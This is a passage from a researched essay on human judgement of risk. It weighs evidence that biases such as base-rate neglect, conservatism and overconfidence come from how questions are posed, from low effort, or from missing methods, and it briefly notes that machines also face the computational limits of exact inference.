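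The argument also applies to machines, because nothing in its first four steps is specific to people. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies the same theorems to minds and machines. It concludes that an agent using Bayesian networks to foresee the consequences of its actions could not expect a fast method that gives even approximate answers for every network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to estimate the sums that exact inference requires. Most of the computation would be done once, during training, and each later answer would take little, but the answers would still be approximate. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) offers an algorithm that is fast on a clearly defined class of problems, but its users can't tell in advance how much computation a given problem will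 need. A computer can easily relate five variables or draw a million samples, so it need not share the human errors that come from using too few variables or samples. It still has to take shortcuts on hard enough problems, and its errors will depend on which shortcuts its designers or its training gave it.

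## Is the fault in the judge or in the question?

The best argument for calling people's errors circumstantial is that the errors vary with how a problem is put. If they came from fixed mental shortcuts, they should stay much the same. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that until about 1970 psychologists thought rather well of people's statistical intuitions. In 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. Within a few years Kahneman and Tversky were reporting that people did not seem to follow those laws. The experiments had changed in that time, though people's minds had not got worse.

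### Opposite errors

In Edwards's experiments on conservatism, the experimenter picked one of the two bags at random and put each chip back before drawing the next, so Bayes' theorem gave a definite answer. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same ratio. When four more reds than blues have been drawn, the odds are (70/30)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People's estimates were less extreme than the correct probabilities.

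Ayton and Pascoe describe how much this finding changed when researchers varied the task. When one bag held 51 blue chips and 49 red, and the other the reverse, two blue draws should have raised people's estimate that the bag was the mostly blue one only from 50% to 52%, but people revised too much on evidence this weak. People who revised their estimate after every chip were less conservative than people who saw all the chips at once, although Bayes' theorem gives the same answer either way. When DuCharme and Peterson replaced the chips with people's heights and asked whether the heights came from a group of men or a group of women, conservatism fell by half.

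Winkler and Murphy suggested in 1973 that people were bringing sensible habits into an artificial situation. Each draw from a bag is independent evidence, but evidence in ordinary life often overlaps. Someone who hears from two neighbours that a bridge is closed learns little from the second if both heard it on the radio. People who treat draws from the bag as if they overlapped in this way will revise their estimates too little. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In an experiment by Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, people predicted football results from half-time scores, a familiar enough task, and still gave the new evidence too little weight.

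Base-rate neglect is the opposite error, in which people let the new evidence decide everything. It also depended on the procedure. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the sketches came from a random draw, which the participants did not see. In fact, they had made the sketches up. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank let people inspect the slips of paper and draw one from an urn themselves. These participants used the base rates, even for the sketch that contained nothing relevant. When the team only told people the proportions, they neglected the base rates again.

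The reversal from conservatism to neglect is weaker evidence against a fixed fault than it looks, because one fixed procedure can produce both errors. Both bags were equally likely at the start, so the chip experiments could not show whether people neglect base rates. A judge might always ignore the base rate and give the evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the factor that should multiply the odds. After four more red chips than blue, she would multiply even odds by 5.4 instead of 30 and say 84%, which is too low. In the mammography problem she would multiply even odds by 2.9 and say 74%, which is far too high and very close to what Eddy's doctors said. But this procedure can't produce the overreaction to the nearly identical bags or the good performance with the urn, which are better evidence that the task matters.

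### Counts in place of percentages

The best-known evidence that the fault is in the question comes from natural frequencies. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told a group of staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test detects every case, then out of 1,000 people one sick person and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, 2002) reports that only 18% of the group came close to this, and 45% answered 95%.

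The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in counts. They asked how many of the people who test positive would have the disease, and 76% of their participants answered correctly. Ayton and Pascoe give 92% for the same research, perhaps because Cosmides and Tooby tried several versions. Asking for the answer as a frequency helped most, and giving the information as frequencies helped almost as much.

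The rewriting changed more than the format, however. The new version explained what a false positive was, that the test never misses a case, and that a lottery had picked the 1,000 people. Someone who took "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false would answer 95%, which is correct on that reading. Some of the Harvard group may therefore have misunderstood a technical term rather than neglected a base rate.

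Counts also make the arithmetic easier. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces the figures for the mammography problem that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used in 1995. Anyone who knows how many women with cancer and how many without it test positive needs only one addition and one division to find the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. They don't have to consider the base rate separately, because the counts already reflect it. The advantage disappears if the counts come from separate groups, as in "80 out of 100 women with cancer and 96 out of 1,000 without", because the sizes of those groups don't reflect how common the disease is.

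Most studies found a much smaller benefit than Cosmides and Tooby did. McDowell and Jacobs presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). In the full version, published in 2017, 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The success rate rose sixfold, but the better format helped about 20 people in every 100 and left 76 with a wrong answer. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015), a review of what improves Bayesian reasoning, likewise reports that people usually do poorly on word problems, despite two decades of progress in improving their performance.

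Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, contrast two accounts of why the format works. The first is that evolution has equipped people to process natural frequencies automatically. The second is that counts let people see that one group lies inside another (the sick people who test positive are some of all those who test positive), and people then have to reason this through. If the processing were automatic, skill with numbers should matter little, so Chapman and Liu's result favours the second account.

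*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports experiments in which people also reasoned better when they could handle the information on a pack of cards, even when the problem gave the probability of a single event rather than counts. Neither having all the groups laid out in the pack nor being more engaged with the task fully explained the improvement. This makes it harder to believe that the mind can only work with frequencies, and supports the broader claim that many people can solve these problems under some conditions but not others.

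Gigerenzer reports that overconfidence disappears in a similar way. When people are asked how sure they are of each answer, their confidence is too high, but when they are asked how many of the last ten questions they got right, their estimates are roughly accurate on average. It's not clear that this removes the error. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers but expects to have got six right is being inconsistent, because 80% confidence in each implies eight right answers.

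### Reading about a risk and meeting it

Psychologists' opinion of people's judgement fell at about the time they changed how they tested it. Gigerenzer describes a 1966 study by Tversky and Edwards in which each of 24 people had 1,000 trials to learn how a device that produced random events behaved. A session took about an hour. In his later work with Kahneman, Tversky used short written problems that people could answer in minutes, with no opportunity to learn.

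People treat a risk differently when they have read about it than when they have experienced it. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap, and Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues have done much of the research on it. In a typical experiment, one group reads that an option has a 10% chance of a bad outcome. The other group gets no figures, but before choosing they can press a button as often as they like to see one outcome at a time. People who read the figure tend to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while those who press the button tend to choose as if it were less likely.

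Many people who learn the odds by pressing the button stop before the rare outcome has come up. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on a description, though some of it remained when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly. So a patient who reads that a drug harms 1 person in 100 and a doctor who has prescribed it fifty times may disagree about the danger without either being careless, since three in five such doctors will never have seen the harm.

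Watching a process can also correct a false idea of how it works. People who commit the gambler's fallacy expect a random sequence to alternate more than it does, so they think a suit that has just come up is less likely to come up again. Ayton and Pascoe cite a 1966 experiment in which people guessed the suit of a card. The fallacy disappeared when participants could see the experimenter return each card and shuffle the deck well. When people can't see this, believing that the same suit is less likely next time is not absurd, because it is true in most card games.

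### Were they errors at all?

Some critics went further and denied that the answers violated any standard that people ought to meet. Much of this dispute concerns a problem about a woman called Linda, who is described as single, outspoken, very bright, and concerned as a student with discrimination and social justice. *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) reports that 86% of a large group of undergraduates without statistical training thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A planner who thinks a reactor failure caused by flooding is more likely than a reactor failure from any cause makes the same mistake.

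Gigerenzer denies that people make a mistake in probability when they judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. On the frequentist view, a probability is the relative frequency of an event in some class of cases, so a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller, has no probability. In ordinary speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or supported by evidence, and Linda's description supports the idea that she is a feminist. When Gigerenzer instead asks how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and feminists, most of the error disappears.

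Samuels and colleagues have two objections. First, if the original question was meaningless, people's answers to it can't have been wrong, and it makes no sense to say that they reason better about frequencies. Second, people should be puzzled by a meaningless question, but they gave confident answers that leaned the same way, and they talk about the chances of single events all the time outside the laboratory. Kahneman and Tversky, in a 1996 reply quoted by Samuels and colleagues, added that Gigerenzer's restriction would exclude many of the most important decisions in people's lives. This objection is especially strong for risk. A patient wants to know whether she will survive her operation, and the frequency among patients like her is useful because it bears on that question.

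The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a more sweeping argument in 1981, which *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew, 2008) reconstructs. Cohen argued that a theory of good reasoning has to rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, because there is nothing else to appeal to. Theorists adjust particular judgements and general principles until the two agree. So normal people must have the competence to meet the standard, and their mistakes are failures of performance, like slips of the tongue by someone who knows her own language perfectly well.

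Ordinary people may think carefully about the gambler's fallacy and still endorse it. Cohen would then have to either count it as good reasoning or let the considered views of experts set the standard, as Edward Stein and others have proposed. But ordinary people may not share the experts' competence. Many people do come to see their mistakes, which Cohen's defenders might take as a sign that these people knew the rule all along. Rysiew replies that they may just have had a good education.

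Another argument is that nobody can be at fault for failing to meet an impossible standard. Stein calls the view that people should reason by principles based on logic and probability the "standard picture" of rationality. Christopher Cherniak pointed out that if this meant checking whether 138 beliefs are consistent by listing every combination of true and false, a person would need a table with 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Similarly, Gilbert Harman pointed out that to be ready for any combination of just ten pieces of evidence, a person would have to store more than a thousand probabilities for each belief she might want to revise. If "ought" implies "can", people are not irrational for failing to do either.

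This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency across everything a person believes. But it does not excuse the wrong answers to the Harvard problem, which takes one division to solve. It also concerns blame, which is often irrelevant when people judge risks. An unnecessary operation harms a patient just as much if her surgeon could not have judged the scan more accurately.

Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. A forager who eats only the mushrooms she recognises ignores nearly everything else about them, but her rule is reliable where people have long since learned which ones are safe. In a country where a deadly species resembles her favourite, the same rule could kill her. Gigerenzer also argues that probability theory applies only to "small worlds", in which people know all the possible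 outcomes in advance. Most of the important decisions people face are not made in small worlds. But disease screening, with its two possible results and known error rates, is about as close to a small world as medicine gets, and people do badly there too.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Kahneman and Tversky divided such errors into errors of comprehension, in which people do not accept the rule they break, and errors of application, in which they know and accept the rule but fail to use it. For example, one of them asked squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said that it made no difference. But a player who wins 55% of the points wins about 66% of games to 9 and 71% of games to 15 (ignoring the rules about serving), because luck matters less over a longer game. Nearly all the players accepted this argument as soon as they heard it. They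 understood that large samples are more reliable, but had not thought of a game of squash as a sample.

The Linda problem is a mixed case. When Kahneman and Tversky offered only the two statements, 50% of psychology graduate students made the error, compared with 86% of untrained undergraduates. When they hid the two statements in a list of eight, more than 80% of both groups made it. Yet 83% of the graduate students accepted the argument that being a bank teller and a feminist must be less probable than being a bank teller, so they had failed to apply a rule they accepted. Only 43% of the untrained students accepted the argument, although 81% of such students had endorsed the same rule in the abstract. To Kahneman and Tversky's surprise, the untrained students seemed to accept the rule only until it conflicted with a strong impression.

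Kahneman and Tversky also accepted part of the case against the questions. People in an experiment expect the experimenter to be helpful and to say only what is relevant, as in any conversation. Kahneman and Tversky asked some people how likely it was that Turkey had more than 5 million inhabitants, and others how likely it was that it had fewer than 65 million. The first group's median guess at the population was then 17 million, and the second group's was 35 million. Both groups could reasonably have treated the number in the question as a hint. But people's guesses also follow a number they have just seen come up on a wheel, which they could not reasonably take as a hint.

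Some statistical rules are hard to accept however they are worded. A road junction with an unusually bad year for accidents will usually have fewer the next year, even if the council does nothing, because part of the bad year was bad luck. Kahneman and Tversky noted that students find this principle, regression to the mean, very difficult despite a lifetime of seeing examples. They thought this was because it conflicts with other beliefs, such as the belief that every systematic effect has a cause. So if the council puts up a road sign after the bad year, people credit the sign for the whole improvement. This fault is in the judge, and a clearer question would probably not remove it.

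### How much is left to fight over

Samuels and colleagues argued that the two camps mostly agree. Kahneman and Tversky's side centrally claims that people's intuitive judgements go wrong on many problems involving probability, and that heuristics are often the reason. According to the central claims of Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby, people judge many such problems well, often because of mechanisms shaped by natural selection. All four claims can be true together. Samuels and colleagues attributed the conflict to overstatements, such as that people have nothing but faulty heuristics, or that nobody need worry about human rationality.

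Samuels and colleagues looked for a real disagreement about how rational people are, using several standards: the laws of probability, accuracy in the situations people now face, accuracy in the situations for which the mind evolved, and doing the best possible within given constraints. They found none on any standard. Their simplest argument is that Gigerenzer and his colleagues try to improve people's reasoning by teaching them to use frequencies, and there would be nothing to improve if the original answers were sound.

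They left open whether problems like the Harvard one have a single correct answer, whether single events have probabilities, and whether terms such as "representativeness", Kahneman and Tversky's name for judging probability by resemblance, are precise enough to explain anything. Gigerenzer's side can also be criticised for imprecision. If people have a mechanism that only accepts frequencies, this explains why it doesn't solve problems stated in percentages, but not why people then neglect base rates instead of giving them too much weight. Some other process must produce that error, and Gigerenzer's side had no detailed theory of it.

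Gigerenzer thinks this peace proposal missed the point, because the two sides disagree about what good reasoning is, not just about how much of it people do. He also thinks that breaking the rules of logic and probability seems to do people little harm. He and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that such violations lead to lower earnings, worse health or shorter lives, and found none. In *Rationality wars*, a reassessment of the debate, Hortal (2025) agrees that Samuels and colleagues underestimated how deep the disagreement goes. He argues that each discipline has a concept of rationality suited to its methods, and that no discipline can refute another's. He therefore thinks policymakers should draw on several. To encourage retirement saving, for example, they could enrol people automatically and also teach them a simple rule about how much to save.

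For judgements of risk, though, the two sides disagree less about the standard than this suggests. Gigerenzer himself defends simple heuristics by arguing that they are accurate. Someone who thinks that 95% of the people who test positive are ill, when 2% are, has broken a rule of logic, but she is also wrong about how many people are ill, whichever definition of rationality is used.

### When nobody rewords the question

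Outside experiments, people seldom receive information about risks in the helpful form. A patient, for example, may get a percentage in a letter. Samuels and colleagues borrow Dan Sperber's distinction between a mental mechanism's proper domain, which is the information that natural selection shaped it to handle, and its actual domain, which is whatever information can now set it off. Cosmides and Tooby argue that early humans learned about risks by meeting events one at a time, so frequencies belong to the proper domain.

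Somebody then has to turn the percentage into counts. To do this, a doctor must first notice that she needs a base rate, which the laboratory's report may well leave out. She must also decide whose base rate to use, which rewording the problem doesn't settle. The disease may affect 1 in 1,000 people in general but 1 in 50 of those who come to her with symptoms. With the Harvard test, the higher base rate raises the chance that a positive result is correct from 2% to 29%.

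Experience provides counts without any conversion, but slowly. If the doctor used the Harvard test on 100 people a year from the general population, she would see about five positive results a year and one real case every ten years. To learn from these results, she would have to find out what happened to all fifty or so people who tested positive over that decade.

People are sometimes right to be sensitive to wording. Gigerenzer cites research by McKenzie and others who argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information. A surgeon who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive is probably recommending the operation, and one who says that 10 out of 100 die is probably warning against it. A patient has good reason to respond differently to the two, provided that the surgeon is honest and competent. But a company can choose the wording that makes its product look safest, and a customer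 who can't translate one form into another has little protection.

Even if public bodies required natural frequencies in every leaflet, about three quarters of readers would still be unable to work out what a positive test means, going by McDowell and Jacobs's averages. The leaflet would serve them better by telling them directly that one in every 51 people who test positive has the disease.

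## Do people judge better when they try harder?

People can try harder on their own, without needing someone else to reword the problem. Most participants in psychologists' experiments had little reason to, because little depended on their answers. Economists have long suspected that this lack of incentive explains many of the errors. In 1986 Richard Thaler summed up their usual comment as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and pointed out that experiments could test it. If that is true, the errors are not inherent even in the weakest sense, because they would disappear once people cared about the answer and took their time.

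### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran the test in Nairobi, where their budget could pay for very large bonuses. They recruited 1,236 university students. Each student answered two questions on one bias without a bonus, then two questions on another bias with one. The bonus for a correct answer was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions, a normal payment for such experiments, and 13,000 shillings in others, more than the students' median monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The size of the bonus was random, but the unpaid questions always came first, so only the comparison between the two bonuses is free of order effects.

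Six tasks tested for the four biases, because two of the biases had both an abstract and an intuitive version. For base-rate neglect, the students worked on the mammography problem and a similar one about a car accident. Each student saw one problem in percentages and the other in counts with a diagram.

The card task tests whether people can look for evidence against a rule. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown. Every card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and a friend claims that every even number has green on the back. Only an even number paired with brown would break the rule, so one has to turn over the 8 and the brown card. People often turn over the green card, which can't break the rule. In the intuitive version, the student has to enforce a minimum drinking age of 18 in a bar, and the cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. The logic is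 the same, and most people see that they must check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 shillings, but the answer is 5, because with a 10-shilling ball the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. In the anchoring task, each student started from a value of about 20 or about 80, depending on the last digit of her phone number, and then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

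The students took the large bonus seriously. They spent 39% longer on each question than students with the standard bonus, who were no slower than students working for nothing. On the base-rate problems in percentages, the average time rose from about five minutes to almost seven and a half. Their answers hardly improved:

| Task | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Largest gain consistent with the data, at 95% confidence |
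|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, drinking in a bar | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the sixth task, which tested anchoring, the high starting value raised estimates by about 30 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the large bonus did not reduce this effect. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% on the easiest task to about 90% on the hardest.

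The version of the problem mattered much more than the size of the bonus. Across all levels of pay, 11% of answers to the base-rate problems were correct when the numbers were given as percentages. With counts, 26% were correct, which is close to the average success rate with natural frequencies in other studies. On the card task, 14% of answers were correct in the abstract version and 57% in the version set in a bar, a difference of 43 percentage points. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

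Specialists overestimated how much bonuses would help. Enke and colleagues gave 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students the results for the unpaid questions and asked them to predict the results with bonuses. They correctly expected the errors to persist, but on average they thought performance would improve by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true results, and nine in ten of those were too optimistic.

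### What effort can buy

The experiment rules out low motivation as the main cause of these four biases. Within each level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. If the extra time caused that difference, the 72 seconds added by the large bonus raised the chance of a correct answer by little more than a percentage point.

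Enke and colleagues suspect that the students lacked problem-solving skills, in particular "the right way of looking at the problem". This would explain why money helped with the bat-and-ball problem. Anyone who checks the tempting answer to that problem can see that the total is wrong, but someone who answers 80% to the mammography problem can spend seven minutes on it without finding a contradiction. The students were also fairly confident in their answers to the base-rate problems, averaging 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, and their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. They may have sensed that the extra work was not helping, or been too confident to look for another method.

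*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) proposed a general explanation for why trying harder may not help. It compared mental effort to labour, and a person's stock of methods, rules and experience to capital. More labour produces little when the worker doesn't have the right tools. In the 74 experiments the paper reviewed, the most common result was that higher pay made no difference to average performance.

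Pay helped most when a task needed only attention or persistence. In one experiment, people learned pairs of digits and nouns, and remembered 55% of the nouns worth five cents but only 18% of those worth one cent. In another, people predicted which students had won honours, and could use a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. The difference is small, but it shows how trying harder can hurt when the best available method is a simple rule that takes little effort.

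Higher pay often reduced the spread of people's answers, even when it didn't change the average. Camerer and Hogarth think this is because paid participants give fewer wild answers through inattention. If they are right, effort reduces noise much more reliably than it reduces bias. Doctors who concentrated harder on Eddy's question might give fewer absurd answers but agree more closely on the wrong answer of 75%.

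Camerer and Hogarth admitted that they had not chosen their studies systematically, but they knew of no replicated study in which higher stakes alone had eliminated a violation of rationality. The Nairobi experiment tested whether higher stakes would have this effect, using much larger sums than most studies.

The anchoring result counts against the resource-rational account of anchoring. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues had reported that people move further from a starting value when mistakes cost more, and Enke and colleagues concluded that their own data contradict this. Perhaps the two findings are compatible, since someone who has no idea how far away Jupiter is can't improve her estimate much by thinking for longer. But the students spent 24% longer on these questions when the bonus was large, so they apparently believed it was worth trying.

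The errors may still be circumstantial, because if the students lacked a method, somebody could teach them one. The experiment lasted about an hour, and Camerer and Hogarth point out that laboratory studies measure what incentives do in the short run, while a person's stock of methods stays fixed. The Nairobi students could only concentrate, which is a small part of what people mean by making an effort. Outside the laboratory, people who care about an answer can also take a class, practise or ask for advice. A student who knew in January that a month's income would depend on solving the mammography problem in June would probably learn how to solve it.

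### Whether intelligence helps

If people judge risk badly because they lack a method, we might expect more intelligent people to do better, because they learn methods more easily and can sometimes work one out for themselves. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that more intelligent people are less prone to some biases but not to others.

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) describe seven studies in which many of the best-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. These included anchoring, the effect of wording on choices, the error in the Linda problem, and myside bias, which is the habit of weighing evidence in favour of one's own side. In a further experiment, however, more able people were better at avoiding certain other errors, including the typical mistake on the card task and denominator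 neglect, as when someone prefers 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because eight is more than one.

A third was probability matching. Suppose a red light comes on 60% of the time and a green one 40%, at random, and people have to guess which will be next. Someone who always guesses red is right 60% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 60% of the trials, which makes them right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Camerer and Hogarth report that people move towards always guessing red when the pay rises, so effort reduces this error, which is also more common among people with lower ability.

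The design of the experiment seems to matter a good deal. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which draws on the work of Stanovich's group, base-rate neglect, anchoring and several other classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. A patient who hears only the survival rate for an operation can't compare her reaction with the one she would have had to the death rate, so however clever she is, she has no cue to correct it. Kahneman and Tversky's psychology graduate students likewise lost their advantage on the Linda problem when the two crucial statements were hidden in a longer list.

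Cognitive ability does correlate with using the right information correctly. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) ran experiments with more than 900 people to study who considers the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. In the mammography problem, this is the false alarm rate of 9.6%. People who saw that they needed this probability and then adjusted their estimates correctly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reasoned better in general.

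These studies probably understate the role of intelligence. Their participants were mostly university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, and this makes any correlation harder to detect. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that scores on tests of rational thinking rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and asks whether rationality and fluid intelligence are distinct. A combined score from many tasks can easily correlate with intelligence even if some of the individual biases don't.

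Being willing to check an answer may matter as well as being able to. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that people's scores on the test predicted how well they avoided biases, even after allowing for intelligence. They think the test measures a tendency to think as little as possible, which ordinary intelligence tests do not measure. This fits the Nairobi experiment, in which money clearly helped only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But the same experiment shows that trying harder for an afternoon does not make people good at base rates. The large bonus helped students with high marks or high intelligence-test scores no more reliably than it helped the others.

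People also have to notice that they need to check. In 2012 West and colleagues described classic biases to people and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. People tended to think they were less prone than others. More able participants showed this "bias blind spot" at least as strongly, although they were no less biased on many of the tasks. People who think an error is mainly a problem for others have little reason to try harder to avoid it.

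### Errors about risk without any risk

Errors that have little to do with risk can also look like attitudes to risk. People tend to value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average payout of $22.50. They also pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss and too little to avoid a large one. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known account of choices between gambles, describes people as giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

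*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the pattern would disappear when the risk was removed. Oprea showed people a set of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery, a participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror", she would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror has no risk, so anyone who values this one at $18 is making a mistake.

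In the main experiment, 184 people valued twelve lotteries and their mirrors. They overvalued the mirrors of small chances and undervalued the mirrors of large ones, and on average this pattern was 97% as strong as for the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued the lotteries further from their average payout (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing anything described in separate parts.

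In Oprea's experiments, people who decided quickly and inconsistently showed the pattern more strongly, and so did people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Making the arithmetic easier, with 4 boxes instead of 100, made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the work of thinking the problem through and make a casual guess instead. In another version, he used university students, trained them more thoroughly and multiplied the stakes by five. The pattern became weaker for both lotteries and mirrors but did not go away. Since he changed all three things together, the higher stakes may not be the reason it weakened.

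Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on questions that checked whether they understood the rules. Among those who made none, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

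Simonsohn also showed how confusion could produce the same pattern. People who pick a value at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average. This is $10 too high for a 10% chance of winning $25 and $10 too low for a 90% chance, so careless answers look like a distorted sense of probability. If the same people are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their errors on the two will also be correlated.

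Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that people made fewer mistakes as they went through them. He showed that participants who had made no mistakes still misvalued the mirrors on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of all the errors were in that direction. The correlation between errors on lotteries and on mirrors also remained.

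Both sides can be right about the numbers, because most of the people who understood the rules from the start valued the mirrors correctly, but a minority made errors large enough to shift the average. The direction of those errors is weak evidence for Oprea, because a scale from $0 to $25 leaves far more room to overvalue $2.50 than to undervalue it. The correlation is better evidence, but people who understood the rules could still have answered carelessly, and Simonsohn found that 12.4% of them gave incoherent answers. Simple choices between two options would avoid the problem with the scale, but the results so far conflict. George Wu found that people treat lotteries and mirrors very differently in such choices, while Ferdinand Vieider found almost no difference.

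Oprea does not reject prospect theory as a description of what people do, but in his *Reply to Data Colada [124]* he stresses that economists have never agreed on what the theory describes. A person who pays $4 for a 10% chance of $25 may be getting what she wants if it describes tastes, but would do better to think again if it describes mistakes. Sprenger (2026) compares three methods for telling such mistakes from real preferences and finds that they differ on which choices a person could improve.

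This dispute concerns what people will pay when they already know the probabilities, so it can't show whether they misjudge probabilities. People also overestimate small proportions when they judge the share of coloured dots on a screen. That task involves no buying and no rule about boxes to misunderstand, so confusion would not explain the overestimates even if it explained all of Oprea's results.

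## Do expertise and training remove the errors?

The students in Nairobi had about an hour, which is too short to learn a new way of thinking about a problem. Professionals have years to learn, and some judge probabilities extremely well. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau collected its forecasters' probabilities of rain or snow from sites across the country. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) plots a quarter of these data, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three periods. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points in the period straight after the forecast, and by only 5 in the most distant period.

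Clinicians can judge probabilities far less accurately than weather forecasters. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a comparison from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. Doctors in another study gave some patients a 90% chance of having pneumonia, but only about 15% of those patients had it.

Some of the doctors may have given high estimates because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Weather forecasters have probably done something similar. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most levels of probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

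Hedging is less likely to explain the results of a study Stuart Oskamp published in 1962. He gave 200 personality profiles to 21 experienced clinical psychologists, 23 trainees and 28 undergraduates. Half the profiles came from men in hospital for psychiatric reasons and half from men there for purely medical reasons. Participants had to say which kind of patient each man was and how sure they were. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% of their answers right and an average confidence of 78%, but the experienced psychologists were overconfident too.

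Oskamp then trained the undergraduates in two matched groups. One group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other group received feedback on their calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Overconfidence fell by roughly half in both groups, but only the students who learned the rules made fewer mistakes about patients. They became as accurate as the best of the experienced psychologists.

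### What calibration leaves out

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, takes both kinds of improvement into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that one can split it into three parts:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + average of (r − f)² − average of (f − c)²

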